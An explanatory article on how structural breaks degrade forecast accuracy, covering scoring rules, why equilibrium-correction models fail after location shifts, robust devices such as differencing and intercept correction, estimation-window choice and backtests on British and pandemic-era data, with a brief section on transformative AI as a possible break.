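# How forecasting accuracy degrades across structural breaks, and what that implies for AI

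## Structural breaks, forecasters and how forecasts are scored

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a data series, such as a shift in the series' average level, its growth rate or the way it moves with other quantities. Every forecast relies on the past in some way, and after a break some relationships that held for decades no longer do. Economists have long worked on the problem because financial crises and changes of law keep making their models less accurate, but people who forecast epidemics or new technologies face it too. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers expect AI to cause a very large break, and most of the track record of the methods for forecasting such an event comes from calmer times.

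A change in British banking law is one example. Economists had modelled how much money people hold from prices, incomes and the interest they give up by holding it. The Banking Act of 1984 then allowed banks to pay interest on deposits that customers can withdraw on demand. People now gave up less interest by holding money, and demand for it moved away from the amount that prices and incomes had previously implied. Someone watching only the economic data would have missed the Act. In *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, the econometricians Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011) use this case to distinguish information about the regular economic forces that a model normally contains from information about outside events in law, politics, technology or war that can shift those forces abruptly.

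### Kinds of break

Breaks in level and breaks in growth rate look different over time. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, a shift in level might remove 5% of output in one year, after which growth resumes at 2% and output stays 5% below its old path permanently. A shift in growth rate might cut growth from 2% to 1%. Output is then 1% below the old path after one year, about 5% below after five years and more than 9% below after ten, and the gap keeps widening. In year five, an observer could not tell from the size of the gap alone which kind of shift had happened. Both are location shifts, in which the long-run average of a variable, or of its growth rate, moves to a new value.

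Forecasters can be slow to recognise a change in a growth rate, as they were with British productivity. Output per hour grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade after it, according to *Trend setters*, an analysis for the Resolution Foundation think tank (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025). The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, repeatedly expected a recovery. It made its largest single downgrade in November 2017, nine years after the crisis, and in March 2025 it still assumed that productivity growth would rise to about 1.25%, roughly halfway between the two decades' averages. In November 2025, the OBR lowered its forecast for average GDP growth by 0.3 percentage points because of weaker underlying productivity (*Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2025).

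Volatility can change while the average stays the same. The US economy became noticeably less volatile after 1984, in a period economists call the Great Moderation. But Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, found that the main economic aggregates had been at least as volatile since 2004 as before 1984. A rise in volatility makes forecast errors larger without pushing them in one direction, and it makes error margins based on the calm years too narrow.

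A turning point is a change of direction, such as the start of a recession or the peak of an epidemic wave. It may or may not be a structural break. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Because this definition concerns only direction, an economy can leave a recession and remain below its earlier peak for years.

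### Why a recession may or may not be a break

Shocks cause booms and slumps even when the process behind an economy has a fixed average and fixed relationships, just as a fair coin produces runs of heads. After such a slump, the economy returns to its old path, and a forecaster who expected the return is right. If the slump instead marks a change in the process, the economy doesn't return to that path, and a forecaster who keeps expecting it to will make errors in the same direction year after year.

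The recession of 2007–09 shows that the distinction is hard to draw even in hindsight. Stock and Watson built a model in which six common factors drive 200 US economic series, and estimated it on data up to the third quarter of 2007. Given the later values of the six factors, which a real forecaster would not have had, the model tracked most of the series well through the slump and the slow recovery. Tests for a change in how the series respond to the factors rejected stability for only 12% to 15% of them, depending on the comparison period, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Stock and Watson interpret this to mean that the shocks were unusually large but of familiar kinds, and that the economy reacted much as it had before. Castle and colleagues, however, cite the same crisis as an example of unanticipated location shifts.

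The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Stock and Watson first subtracted a slowly moving average from every series, so their tests concern how the series move together and provide little evidence about lasting changes in the averages. They did find such a change, but it was older and more gradual. Trend growth in US employment fell from 2.4% a year in 1965 to 0.9% in 2005, mainly for demographic reasons, and this explains most of the slow recovery in jobs. Even if the process was stable, forecasters in 2007 could not necessarily have foreseen the recession, because they did not have the later values of the factors.

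Whether a break has happened also depends on the model. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, give the example of a series whose average changes on a certain date. The change is a break for a model with a single fixed average, but not for a model that already includes a switch to the new average on that date. Including the switch requires knowing the date and size of the change, and Clements and Hendry add that breaks are generally easier to understand in retrospect than when they occur.

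### Foreseeing, recognising, recovering

People who ask whether forecasters got a crisis right often conflate three tasks: foreseeing the break, recognising it while it happens, and forecasting well afterwards. A method can be good at one and useless at another.

Foreseeing a break is the most demanding. Castle and colleagues list six necessary conditions. The break must be predictable in principle; relevant information must exist; the forecaster must have it at the forecast origin, the date on which the forecast is made; the model must incorporate it; there must be a workable way to choose that model; and the resulting forecasts must be accurate enough to use. Their example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. No relevant information existed at the time for predicting the undersea earthquake that caused it. Once the wave was moving, instruments like those already used in the Pacific could have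 warned coastal areas, but the Indian Ocean had none. They concede that they have "no positive and clear-cut economic examples" of a break forecast in advance.

A correct warning can also look like a false alarm, because people may act on it and prevent the event. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver whose newly repaired brakes work in an emergency. Nobody in that position goes back to the garage to complain that the predicted accident didn't happen.

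Recognition takes time because early data are few and subject to revision. The NBER committee announced the December 2007 peak on 1 December 2008, when eleven of the recession's eighteen months had already passed. Since 1980 its delays have ranged from four months, for the peak of February 2020, to 21 months, for the trough of March 1991. The committee deliberately waits until it has no doubt, so a forecaster willing to risk mistakes could move faster. But the committee only has to establish that activity changed direction, while a forecaster trying to recognise a break must also judge that the change will last. Small breaks are hard to date even with the full data. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey of the statistical methods, notes that a standard way of calculating the margin of error around a break's date is unreliable when the break is small.

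Forecasting accurately after a break takes less insight than predicting the break. A forecaster who neither saw the break coming nor understands its cause can still stop expecting a return to the old average. The British productivity forecasts went wrong mainly at this stage. In *The Missing Link*, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a British research institute, attributes the persistent over-prediction since 2010 largely to an assumed return to the average.

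### The methods

The simplest starting point for a forecast is a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. If 3 of 20 similar countries had a banking crisis within a decade, the base rate is 15%. Trend extrapolation extends past growth into the future. Statistical models estimate patterns from past data, and causal models add a theory of what causes what, such as how contact between people spreads an infection. Some statistical rules, called robust devices, drop the old average or replace it quickly. Their forecasts recover soon after a break but are noisier in normal times.

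Other methods rely on people. In expert judgment, a specialist weighs the evidence, with or without a model. Superforecasters are people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments, where participants assign probabilities to future events and organisers score the forecasts afterwards. Markets pool the judgment of many people with money at stake, through the prices of shares and bonds or, in prediction markets, of contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Forecasters can also combine several forecasts into an ensemble, often by taking the median.

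These methods differ in the information they can use. An extrapolated trend leaves out news of a bill before parliament, while a specialist or a trader can react to that news the same day, though not necessarily in the right direction.

### Scoring a number

The most common score for a numerical forecast is its average error. Suppose inflation was 2% last year and a forecaster predicts 2% for each of the next five years. The natural comparison is a baseline forecast, a simple rule that takes no skill, in this case "no change from the last value".

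| Year | Actual inflation (%) | Steady forecast (%) | Its error | No-change baseline (%) | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Over the first four years, the steady forecast has an average error of 1.25 points, compared with 1.5 for the baseline. Neither predicted the jump in year four. By the end of year five, the baseline is ahead, with an average error of 1.2 against 1.8 for the steady forecast. Had inflation dropped back to 2% in year five, the steady forecast would have averaged 1.0 and the baseline 2.0. The ranking therefore depends on whether the jump was temporary or a structural break, which nobody could tell from the data in year four.

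Many studies square the errors before averaging them, which gives large misses far more weight. In the first four years of the table, the miss in year four accounts for 97% of the steady forecast's total squared error. The choice of score also affects which forecast is best to give. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that forecasters scored on absolute error do best to give the median of what they expect, while those scored on squared error do best to give the mean. If there is a 90% chance of 2% inflation and a 10% chance of 12%, the median is 2%, which ignores the possible break, and the mean is 3%, which matches neither outcome.

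A model's forecasts can also be compared with its own past performance, and Clements and Hendry describe tests of whether its errors on new data are larger than its fit to the old data would suggest. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* points out that errors can grow or shrink simply because the shocks became larger or smaller, so a failed test does not by itself show that the model is wrong.

### Scoring a range or a probability

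Careful forecasters give a range as well as a number. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Of twenty 95% ranges, about nineteen should contain the outcome; if only twelve do, coverage is 60% and the forecaster was overconfident. The width of the ranges must be measured too, because a range from minus infinity to infinity always contains the outcome.

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

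| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

If one of twenty events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 5% chance averages a Brier score of 0.0475, while one who said 50% each time averages 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster does better overall, despite scoring far worse on the event that happened. The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. They score better when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, which is called calibration, and when their forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.

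### What one dramatic event can prove

The public usually starts judging forecasters after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's supreme court did not clear the scientists until 2015. After the financial crisis, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight.

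A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows the problem with judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes. They drew 10,000 outcomes at random and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those same forecasts. Over all outcomes, the good forecaster had an average error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error was 1.16 and the good forecaster's was 1.35, so anyone who looked only at those cases would have chosen the worse forecaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe benefit from exaggerating its probability, since nobody checks the warnings that come to nothing. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened,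 so that every 20% warning counts, whether or not the event followed.

A single event still provides some evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a crash at 20% every year and another puts it at 5%. A crash favours the first by four to one. Each year without a crash favours the second by 95 to 80, so about eight such years cancel out one crash. A fair comparison therefore needs the whole run of forecasts, and preferably several breaks. Adding more forecasts of the same break helps little, because if fifty forecasters all missed one crisis for the same reason, their misses are closer to one observation than to fifty.

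### Transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser explains that most people who read the definition imagine much too small a change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

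The definition refers to effects and doesn't specify which abilities would produce them. Economists writing on the subject use the same criterion, but *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* also predicts that AI may match or exceed human thinking in virtually all domains within a decade. Forecasting abilities is different from forecasting effects, because AI could reach a given level of ability years before output, employment or living standards moved much. And if the transition took the form of a shift in growth rate, output would stay close to its old path for the first few years, as in the economy whose growth fell from 2% to 1%.

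## Why breaks make good models fail

A model that describes the past exactly can start to fail from one month to the next, even though models that leave out much of what matters can forecast tolerably for decades. Clements and Hendry, later joined by Castle and others, have studied why since the 1990s. Most flaws in a model make its forecasts less precise without biasing them. But a location shift, which is a change in the average of the series being forecast, biases them all in the same direction for as long as the forecaster relies on the old average.

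### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a town's gas demand on a winter day is 100 units, minus 3 units for every degree of outdoor temperature, plus random noise. The temperature averages 5 degrees, so demand averages 85. A forecaster who ignores temperature predicts 85 every day. Leaving out temperature makes the forecasts less precise, since they are too low on cold days and too high on mild ones, but it doesn't bias them, since the errors average zero. Next winter's errors will be about as large as last winter's.

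If winters then warm to an average of 7 degrees, demand averages 79 and the forecasts are 6 units too high on average. A model that included temperature would stay accurate. But if households insulate their homes and the 100 in the formula falls to 94, that model also over-predicts by 6 units a day, although it was exactly right before the insulation.

Clements and Hendry sort all the sources of forecast error by whether they add noise that averages out or cause bias. Omitted variables, imprecise estimates and random shocks normally add noise. So do many changes in how strongly one variable responds to another, provided the long-run average stays the same. Shifts in that average cause bias.

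Hendry and Mizon (2012) demonstrate this with artificial data in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*. Each value in their series is the sum of a constant, a fraction of the previous value, an outside variable and noise. They forecast the last ten of fifty values one step at a time, and they cut the fraction from 0.8 to 0.4 for the first five of those ten.

| Constant | Model before the change | Long-run average before | Long-run average during the change | Forecasts |
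|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | Right, or missing the outside variable | 0 | 0 | Barely affected |
| Stays at 10 | Exactly right | 50 | 17 | Fail badly |
| Rises from 10 to 50 | Missing the outside variable | 100 | 100 | Barely affected |

A series with a constant of 10 and a carry-over of 0.8 has a long-run average of 50, because 10 plus 0.8 times 50 is 50. With a carry-over of 0.4, the average is about 17. In the last row, the outside variable averages 10, and the two large changes happen to offset each other exactly, so the average doesn't move. The model therefore forecasts well even though almost everything about it is wrong. Each row rests on a single random draw, but Hendry and Mizon derive the same result algebraically.

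Forecasting success is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, and failure after a break is weak evidence that the model was wrong before it.

### Why the errors keep the same sign

Most standard economic models have a built-in long-run average, and their forecasts move back towards it from wherever the series is now. Economists call these equilibrium-correction models. They include ordinary regressions, the large models central banks use and the usual models of market volatility.

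Take a series with an average of 50 that closes a fifth of any gap to its average each period. The average then falls to 20, but the model still contains 50. Leaving out the noise, this happens:

| Period after the shift | Previous value | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 44.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 35.4 | 6 |
| Much later | 20.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 6 |

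The error is always a fifth of the 30-point shift. New data don't reduce it, because the model uses each new value only as the starting point for a return to 50. From the second period on, the model predicts a rise every time, while the series falls and then stays flat. The British productivity forecasts after 2008 had the same pattern. Forecasts further ahead have even larger errors. Once the series has settled at 20, the model's long-range forecast is close to 50.

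Re-estimating the model after a break improves its forecasts only slowly if the forecaster keeps all the old data, because a few new observations carry little weight against a hundred old ones.

### When to drop the old average

The simplest case shows how large a shift must be before abandoning the old average improves forecasts. In this case, a series is a fixed average plus independent noise with variance s², so s is the typical size of the noise. At some point, the average shifts by d.

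A forecaster who keeps predicting the old average makes an error of d plus the new noise. Squaring this gives d², plus the noise squared, plus a cross term that averages to zero. The expected squared error is therefore s² + d².

Once the shift is past, a forecaster who repeats the last value makes an error that doesn't depend on d. The last value and the next one share the same new average, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The error is then the difference between two independent noise terms, each with variance s², so the expected squared error is 2s².

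Repeating the last value is therefore more accurate than using the old average if d is greater than s. If nothing moved, its squared error is twice that of the old average.

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know whether a shift has happened. If the probability is q, the old average has an expected squared error of s² + qd², and repeating the last value still has 2s². Switching pays when q is greater than s²/d². With s equal to 1:

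| Size of shift (d) | Old average, if the shift happened | Last value | Switching pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | Never pays |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Never pays |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 26 | 2 | 4% |

A forecaster who sees a one-in-five chance that the average has shifted by three times the usual noise should stop using the old average, if the only choices are to keep it or drop it entirely. If the possible shift is only twice the noise, a one-in-five chance is too small to justify dropping it.

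The calculation assumes that any shift came before the last observation. Repeating the last value can help forecasts recover from such a shift, but it doesn't protect against one that comes between the last observation and the next. In that case, its expected squared error is 2s² + d², which is worse than the old average's s² + d².

Castle and colleagues found the same in a more realistic simulation, with 1,000 artificial series whose average began to move in period 95. The initial shock was four times as large as the noise, and every method missed it. In the following periods, the uncorrected model had a typical error of about 4.1, while adjusting the forecasts by the model's last error reduced this to about 1.5. When they reduced the shock to 0.8 times the noise, the correction made the forecasts worse.

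### When the growth rate changes

If a quantity that has doubled every year starts to double every six months, an extrapolation of the old trend will be too low by a factor of two after one year, four after two years, and so on.

| Time since the change | Actual multiple | Old trend | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 3 months | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
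| 6 months | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years | 64 | 8 | 8 |

The gap of 6% after one month could easily be mistaken for noise, but after two years the forecast is too low by a factor of 4. If the forecaster starts again from the latest figure each January but keeps the old growth rate, the forecast for the following January is still too low by a factor of 2 every time. Repeating the last value is worse than using the old trend here, because that forecast is too low by a factor of 4 after one year.

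The remedy, one of the devices that Clements and Hendry analyse, is to repeat the latest growth rate instead of the latest level. Growth is measured here in logarithms, so that successive periods add up. Suppose that growth in each period equals an average plus independent noise of variance s², and that the average has moved by d. Over h periods, a forecast that uses the old average misses by hd on average, and its expected squared error is hs² + h²d². The latest growth rate contains one period's noise, which is repeated h times when that rate is used, so the forecast's expected squared error is hs² + h²s². As before, repeating the latest rate is more accurate if d is greater than s.

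But switching needlessly does much more harm at long horizons. If the growth rate hasn't changed, the old rate has an expected squared error of only hs². Using the latest rate multiplies this by 1 + h, which is 2 for a forecast one period ahead and 11 for one ten periods ahead. Averaging the last five growth figures would reduce the 11 to 3, but after a change the forecaster would have to wait until all five figures came from after it.

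### Robust devices as insurance

Forecasters can usually find a middle ground between relying on a full model and repeating the last value by using an intercept correction, which keeps the model and adds its latest error to the next forecast. In the series whose average fell from 50 to 20, the model's forecast was 6 too high in the first period after the drop. Subtracting 6 from its next forecast of 45.2 gives 39.2, which matches the actual value exactly.

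Differencing removes the old average by forecasting changes instead of levels. That series carries over 0.8 of each deviation from its average, so each change is, apart from noise, 0.8 times the previous one. After the fall from 50 to 44, the forecast is a further fall of 4.8, which again gives 39.2. The forecaster doesn't need to know that the average has moved or what its new value is. Clements and Hendry explain that the latest change already includes the effect of everything now acting on the series, even variables the forecaster doesn't know about.

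It also includes the latest noise, and that is the price of the insurance. In the simulation by Hendry and Mizon in which the average fell from 50 to 17, differencing cut the typical error over the last nine forecasts from 3.8 to 2.0. Over all ten, it cut the error only from 6.6 to 5.5, because both methods missed the first drop. In a stable version of the series, differencing raised the error from 0.87 to 1.0. That is a modest premium, and smaller than in the simplest case, where the typical error rises by about 40%. (The squared error doubles, and its square root rises by a factor of 1.41.)

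The devices can also react to things that aren't breaks. If a strike halves a factory's output for one month, an intercept correction carries the loss into the next forecast, just when output recovers. Similarly, if preliminary estimates of a series tend to be lower than the revised figures used to estimate the model, the difference looks like a location shift even though the economy hasn't changed. Clements and Hendry also concede that a device that repeats the latest growth "does not really 'forecast'" and only follows events closely.

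Forecasts are still needed after a break, and a forecasting device that adapts can matter for decisions many years ahead. Castle and colleagues describe how Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had to forecast television advertising revenue 40 quarters ahead to set a licence fee. New channels and internet advertising were disrupting the market just before the forecast origin in 2003. A differenced model predicted a decade of decline, although the economy was doing well.

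Pooling several forecasts spreads the risk. For example, if there is a 25% chance that a series has shifted by twice the noise's standard deviation, the old average and the last value both have an expected squared error of 2 times the noise variance, while a forecast halfway between them has an expected squared error of 1.5 times. The halfway forecast corrects for half of the shift if it happened, and includes only half of the latest noise if it didn't.

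Averaging forecasts helps when they fail in different ways. If a shift makes one model 4 too high and another 2 too low, their average is only 1 too high. But averaging doesn't help if both are 4 too high because they omit the variable that shifted. Clements and Hendry add that a large pool can dilute a few good models with many bad ones, and they recommend including differenced and corrected versions of the main models. The gains can be small. In work by Stock and Watson that Clements and Hendry cite, combining forecasts from different economic indicators cut the squared error by about 5% compared with a simple benchmark in the period around the 2001 US recession.

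### How much old data to keep

Once several observations have arrived since a shift, their average is a better forecast than the last value alone. It may even help to include some data from before the shift. Suppose the forecaster has four observations from after it, and s is again 1. The expected squared errors are:

| Data averaged | No shift | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value only | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
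| Four values since the shift | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Those plus 4 older values | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 2.13 |
| Those plus 20 older values | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 3.82 |

Including data from before the break makes the estimated average less noisy but pulls that average towards a level that no longer applies. When the shift is half the size of the noise, keeping a few old values gives the best forecast, but when it is twice the size of the noise, keeping even four makes the forecast worse.

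*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proves this trade-off for regression models under simplifying assumptions. Forecasters should keep more of the old data if the break was small, if few observations have come in since, or if the data became noisier at the break, which makes the older observations relatively more informative. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that, for series that depend on their own past values, the best window also depends on whether the break made the series more or less persistent.

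This is hard to apply because forecasters have to estimate the date and size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on simulated data, with 5,000 runs per set-up. In one test, a small break came after observation 25 of 100, and the standard dating method placed it at observation 16 on average. A method that used such estimates to calculate the ideal amount of old data to keep generally did slightly worse than discarding everything before the estimated break. Two other methods don't need a break date. One chooses the window that would have best predicted the most recent data, and the other averages the forecasts from many windows. Averaging worked well when breaks were small, and discarding the old data worked well when they were large enough to date easily. However, the simulated breaks left the long-run average unchanged, so these rankings may not hold for location shifts.

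Many breaks that statistical tests detect are too small to be worth acting on. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive how large a break must be for a forecast using only the data since the break to be more accurate than one using all the data. If the date is known, the break must be larger than the uncertainty in its estimated size. With the four new and twenty old observations in the table, that is about 0.55 times the noise. The threshold is higher if the forecaster must also estimate the date. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a summary of this research, gives this higher threshold on a standardised scale. It is about three standard deviations for a break early in the sample, and lower for later breaks, but always above one. In a large set of US economic and financial series, Boot and Pick found that breaks large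 enough to matter for forecasting were between a third and half as common as a standard test indicated.

After a large break, however, keeping the old data can cancel out the benefit of understanding what happened. In the simulation by Castle and colleagues, the series shifted because an outside variable suddenly began to affect it. They included this variable in one model and estimated the model on all the data. The variable's true effect after the shift was 1, but the estimate was close to 0 because the variable had had no effect in the first 94 periods. As a result, the model forecast no better than one without the variable.

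Recent methods use the data to keep adjusting the window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) estimates how much a bank or investor could lose on very bad days. Each day, its method picks the longest stretch of recent history whose estimate fits every shorter recent stretch about as well as that stretch's own estimate does. The method reacted faster to the 2008 crisis and COVID-19 than fixed windows or the full history did, and it was often, though not always, more accurate. No method has emerged as the best overall, and when Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared methods on 60 economic series, none was consistently the best after breaks.

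### Forecasting the break itself

A forecaster who saw a shift coming wouldn't need these safeguards. Castle and colleagues apply their six conditions for foreseeing a break to the 2004 tsunami and the 2007–09 financial crisis, but the crisis only partly meets them.

Some causes of the 2008 financial crisis were in place beforehand, such as risky mortgages and banks' heavy borrowing. Others depended on decisions that could have gone differently, such as the US authorities letting the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail after Bear Stearns, another investment bank, had found a buyer. Some of the relevant information existed at the time, but the scale of the loans that banks kept off their balance sheets came to light only later. Economists find it difficult to build a model around such information, and they disagree about how to choose between models. Castle and colleagues conclude that any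 forecast of the break's timing and size would have had very wide margins of error, with no reliable way to measure them.

Whether an event is predictable also depends on what the observer can see. In October 1769, a Māori watching the sea from the coast of New Zealand could not have predicted Captain Cook's arrival, but an observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have seen his ship coming.

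Adding variables to a model doesn't remove the difficulty. If a jump in house prices explains a jump in lending, the forecaster still has to predict the jump in house prices, unless it happens early enough to serve as a warning. Some models avoid this by including a threshold, so that the series jumps whenever a variable crosses a certain level. But forecasters can estimate the threshold only from earlier breaks of the same kind. In Castle and colleagues' simulations of such a series, knowing the form of the threshold helped most at the moment of a break, and mainly when breaks were moderate in size and fairly frequent. When breaks were large but rare, simple models often did better.

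Castle and colleagues write that whether breaks are predictable from information available in advance "remains unknown as yet". The theory doesn't give the date or size of the next break. A forecaster can estimate the usual noise, s, from past data, but has to find the probability of a shift, q, and its size, d, elsewhere, and the choice of method can depend entirely on q and d. For a possible shift of three times the noise, a forecaster who puts the probability at 5% should keep the old average, while one who puts it at 20% should drop the average. If the series has never had such a shift before, its history can't show which forecaster is right.

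## Tests of statistical methods on simulated and past breaks

Forecasters rarely know how likely a break is, but researchers can measure how much accuracy each method loses when one happens. They either add breaks to simulated data or run a backtest, in which they apply the methods to a historical period as if they didn't know the outcome.

### The same series with and without a break

The cleanest test compares forecasts for series that are identical except for the break. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated 300 artificial monthly series of 144 values each, then made a copy of each series and added one lasting jump in level to it, three times the typical standard deviation of the series. They did this five times for each of several jump dates. They then used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions, so any difference in error comes from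 the jump.

The simplest method, seasonal naive, repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS fits an exponential smoothing model, which updates its estimates with each new value and gives recent values more weight. NHITS is a small neural network, which in this test used only the latest 18 months of data for each forecast. Errors are scaled so that 1 equals the average error of seasonal naive on the earlier data.

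| When the jump happened | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump (error) | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the first forecast (added error) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

The seasonal rule's losses can be explained by counting the outdated values it copies. If the jump came six months before the first forecast, six of the twelve values are outdated. The rule uses each of those six twice over 18 months, so 12 of the 18 forecasts are wrong by the full jump. If the jump came one month before, 17 are wrong. The added error should therefore be 17/12, or 1.42, times as large in the second case, which matches the observed ratio.

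NHITS was the most accurate method without a jump, but a jump six months before the first forecast nearly tripled its error, to 2.11. AutoETS's error rose only to 0.96, because six months of new values were enough for it to move most of the way to the new level. With only one month of new values, AutoETS lost almost as much accuracy as the seasonal rule. Jumps years in the past also made it slightly less accurate, probably because a large jump in the data makes it react more strongly to ordinary noise.

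The authors work at Nixtla, which develops SynForecast, but Challu also helped create NHITS, the model that lost the most accuracy after a recent jump. The test covers only one size of jump and one family of series, and a network with a longer input window might have done better.

### British output and unemployment

The econometricians who developed the robust devices also tested them on British data. They estimated models of output growth on data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast up to 14 quarters, one at a time, from early 2008 to mid-2011. Some models were autoregressions, which forecast a series from its own past. Others were vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several series together, in this case output, inflation and interest rates, from the recent values of all of them.

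The models that fitted the past most closely made large errors in the recession, though corrected versions of them did well. The VAR's forecasts were among the worst, but differencing the VAR while keeping its estimated coefficients produced some of the best. For annual growth, autoregressions with an intercept correction were the most accurate. These corrected models also tended to outperform cruder methods that use no estimated relationships, such as repeating the last value. The relationships estimated before 2008 were therefore still useful once the forecasts no longer depended on the old average.

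Unemployment forecasts for the same period needed no correction. The researchers estimated models on annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast 2009 to 2014, using the long-term interest rate minus both inflation and output growth as their main explanatory variable. Output fell by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In 1991–92, a 2% fall in output had raised it from 7% to 10%. A model that used output growth alone predicted a much larger rise. The model with interest rates did well because the Bank of England had cut rates sharply, which largely offset the fall in growth. Average unemployment didn't shift, and correcting the forecasts made them worse in 2010.

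The researchers repeated the unemployment test on two earlier periods of upheaval, and the ranking changed each time.

| Series and forecast period | Most accurate methods |
|---|---|
| Annual output growth, 2008–2011 | Autoregressions with an intercept correction |
| Quarterly output growth, 2008–2011 | Differenced VAR |
| Unemployment, 2009–2014 | Uncorrected models that allowed for earlier breaks |
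| Unemployment, 1944–1949 | Repeating the last value; repeating the latest change |
| Unemployment, 1975–1980 | VAR with an intercept correction; repeating the latest change |

A forecast that pooled the methods never ranked first or second. Pooling spreads the risk, but it didn't match the gain from correcting the right model.

The output test also had one advantage over real forecasting, because it used the figures available in July 2011. A forecaster in 2008 had only first estimates, which can mislead an intercept correction.

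### Repairs after March 2020

The pandemic produced data so extreme that economists had to decide whether to use them. In April 2020, US payroll employment fell by nearly 16 times the previous one-month record. Standard estimation minimises squared errors, so a few such months can outweigh decades of ordinary ones and distort the estimated relationships between variables.

The easiest way to handle the extreme months of the COVID-19 pandemic is to drop them from the data. In *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2022) found that this may be acceptable for estimating a VAR's coefficients but not for forecasting, because it may underestimate uncertainty. They had put this more strongly in 2020, writing in the abstract of *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020* that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". They instead keep the extreme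 months but allow shocks to be much larger from March 2020. Those months then have little influence on the coefficients, and the forecast ranges become wider.

Economists still use versions of this repair. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025), which estimates how far output is from its sustainable level, adapts the repair to quarterly data. The paper estimates its model's main parameters from data up to the end of 2019 and uses a separate factor to account for unusual movements in 2020 and 2021.

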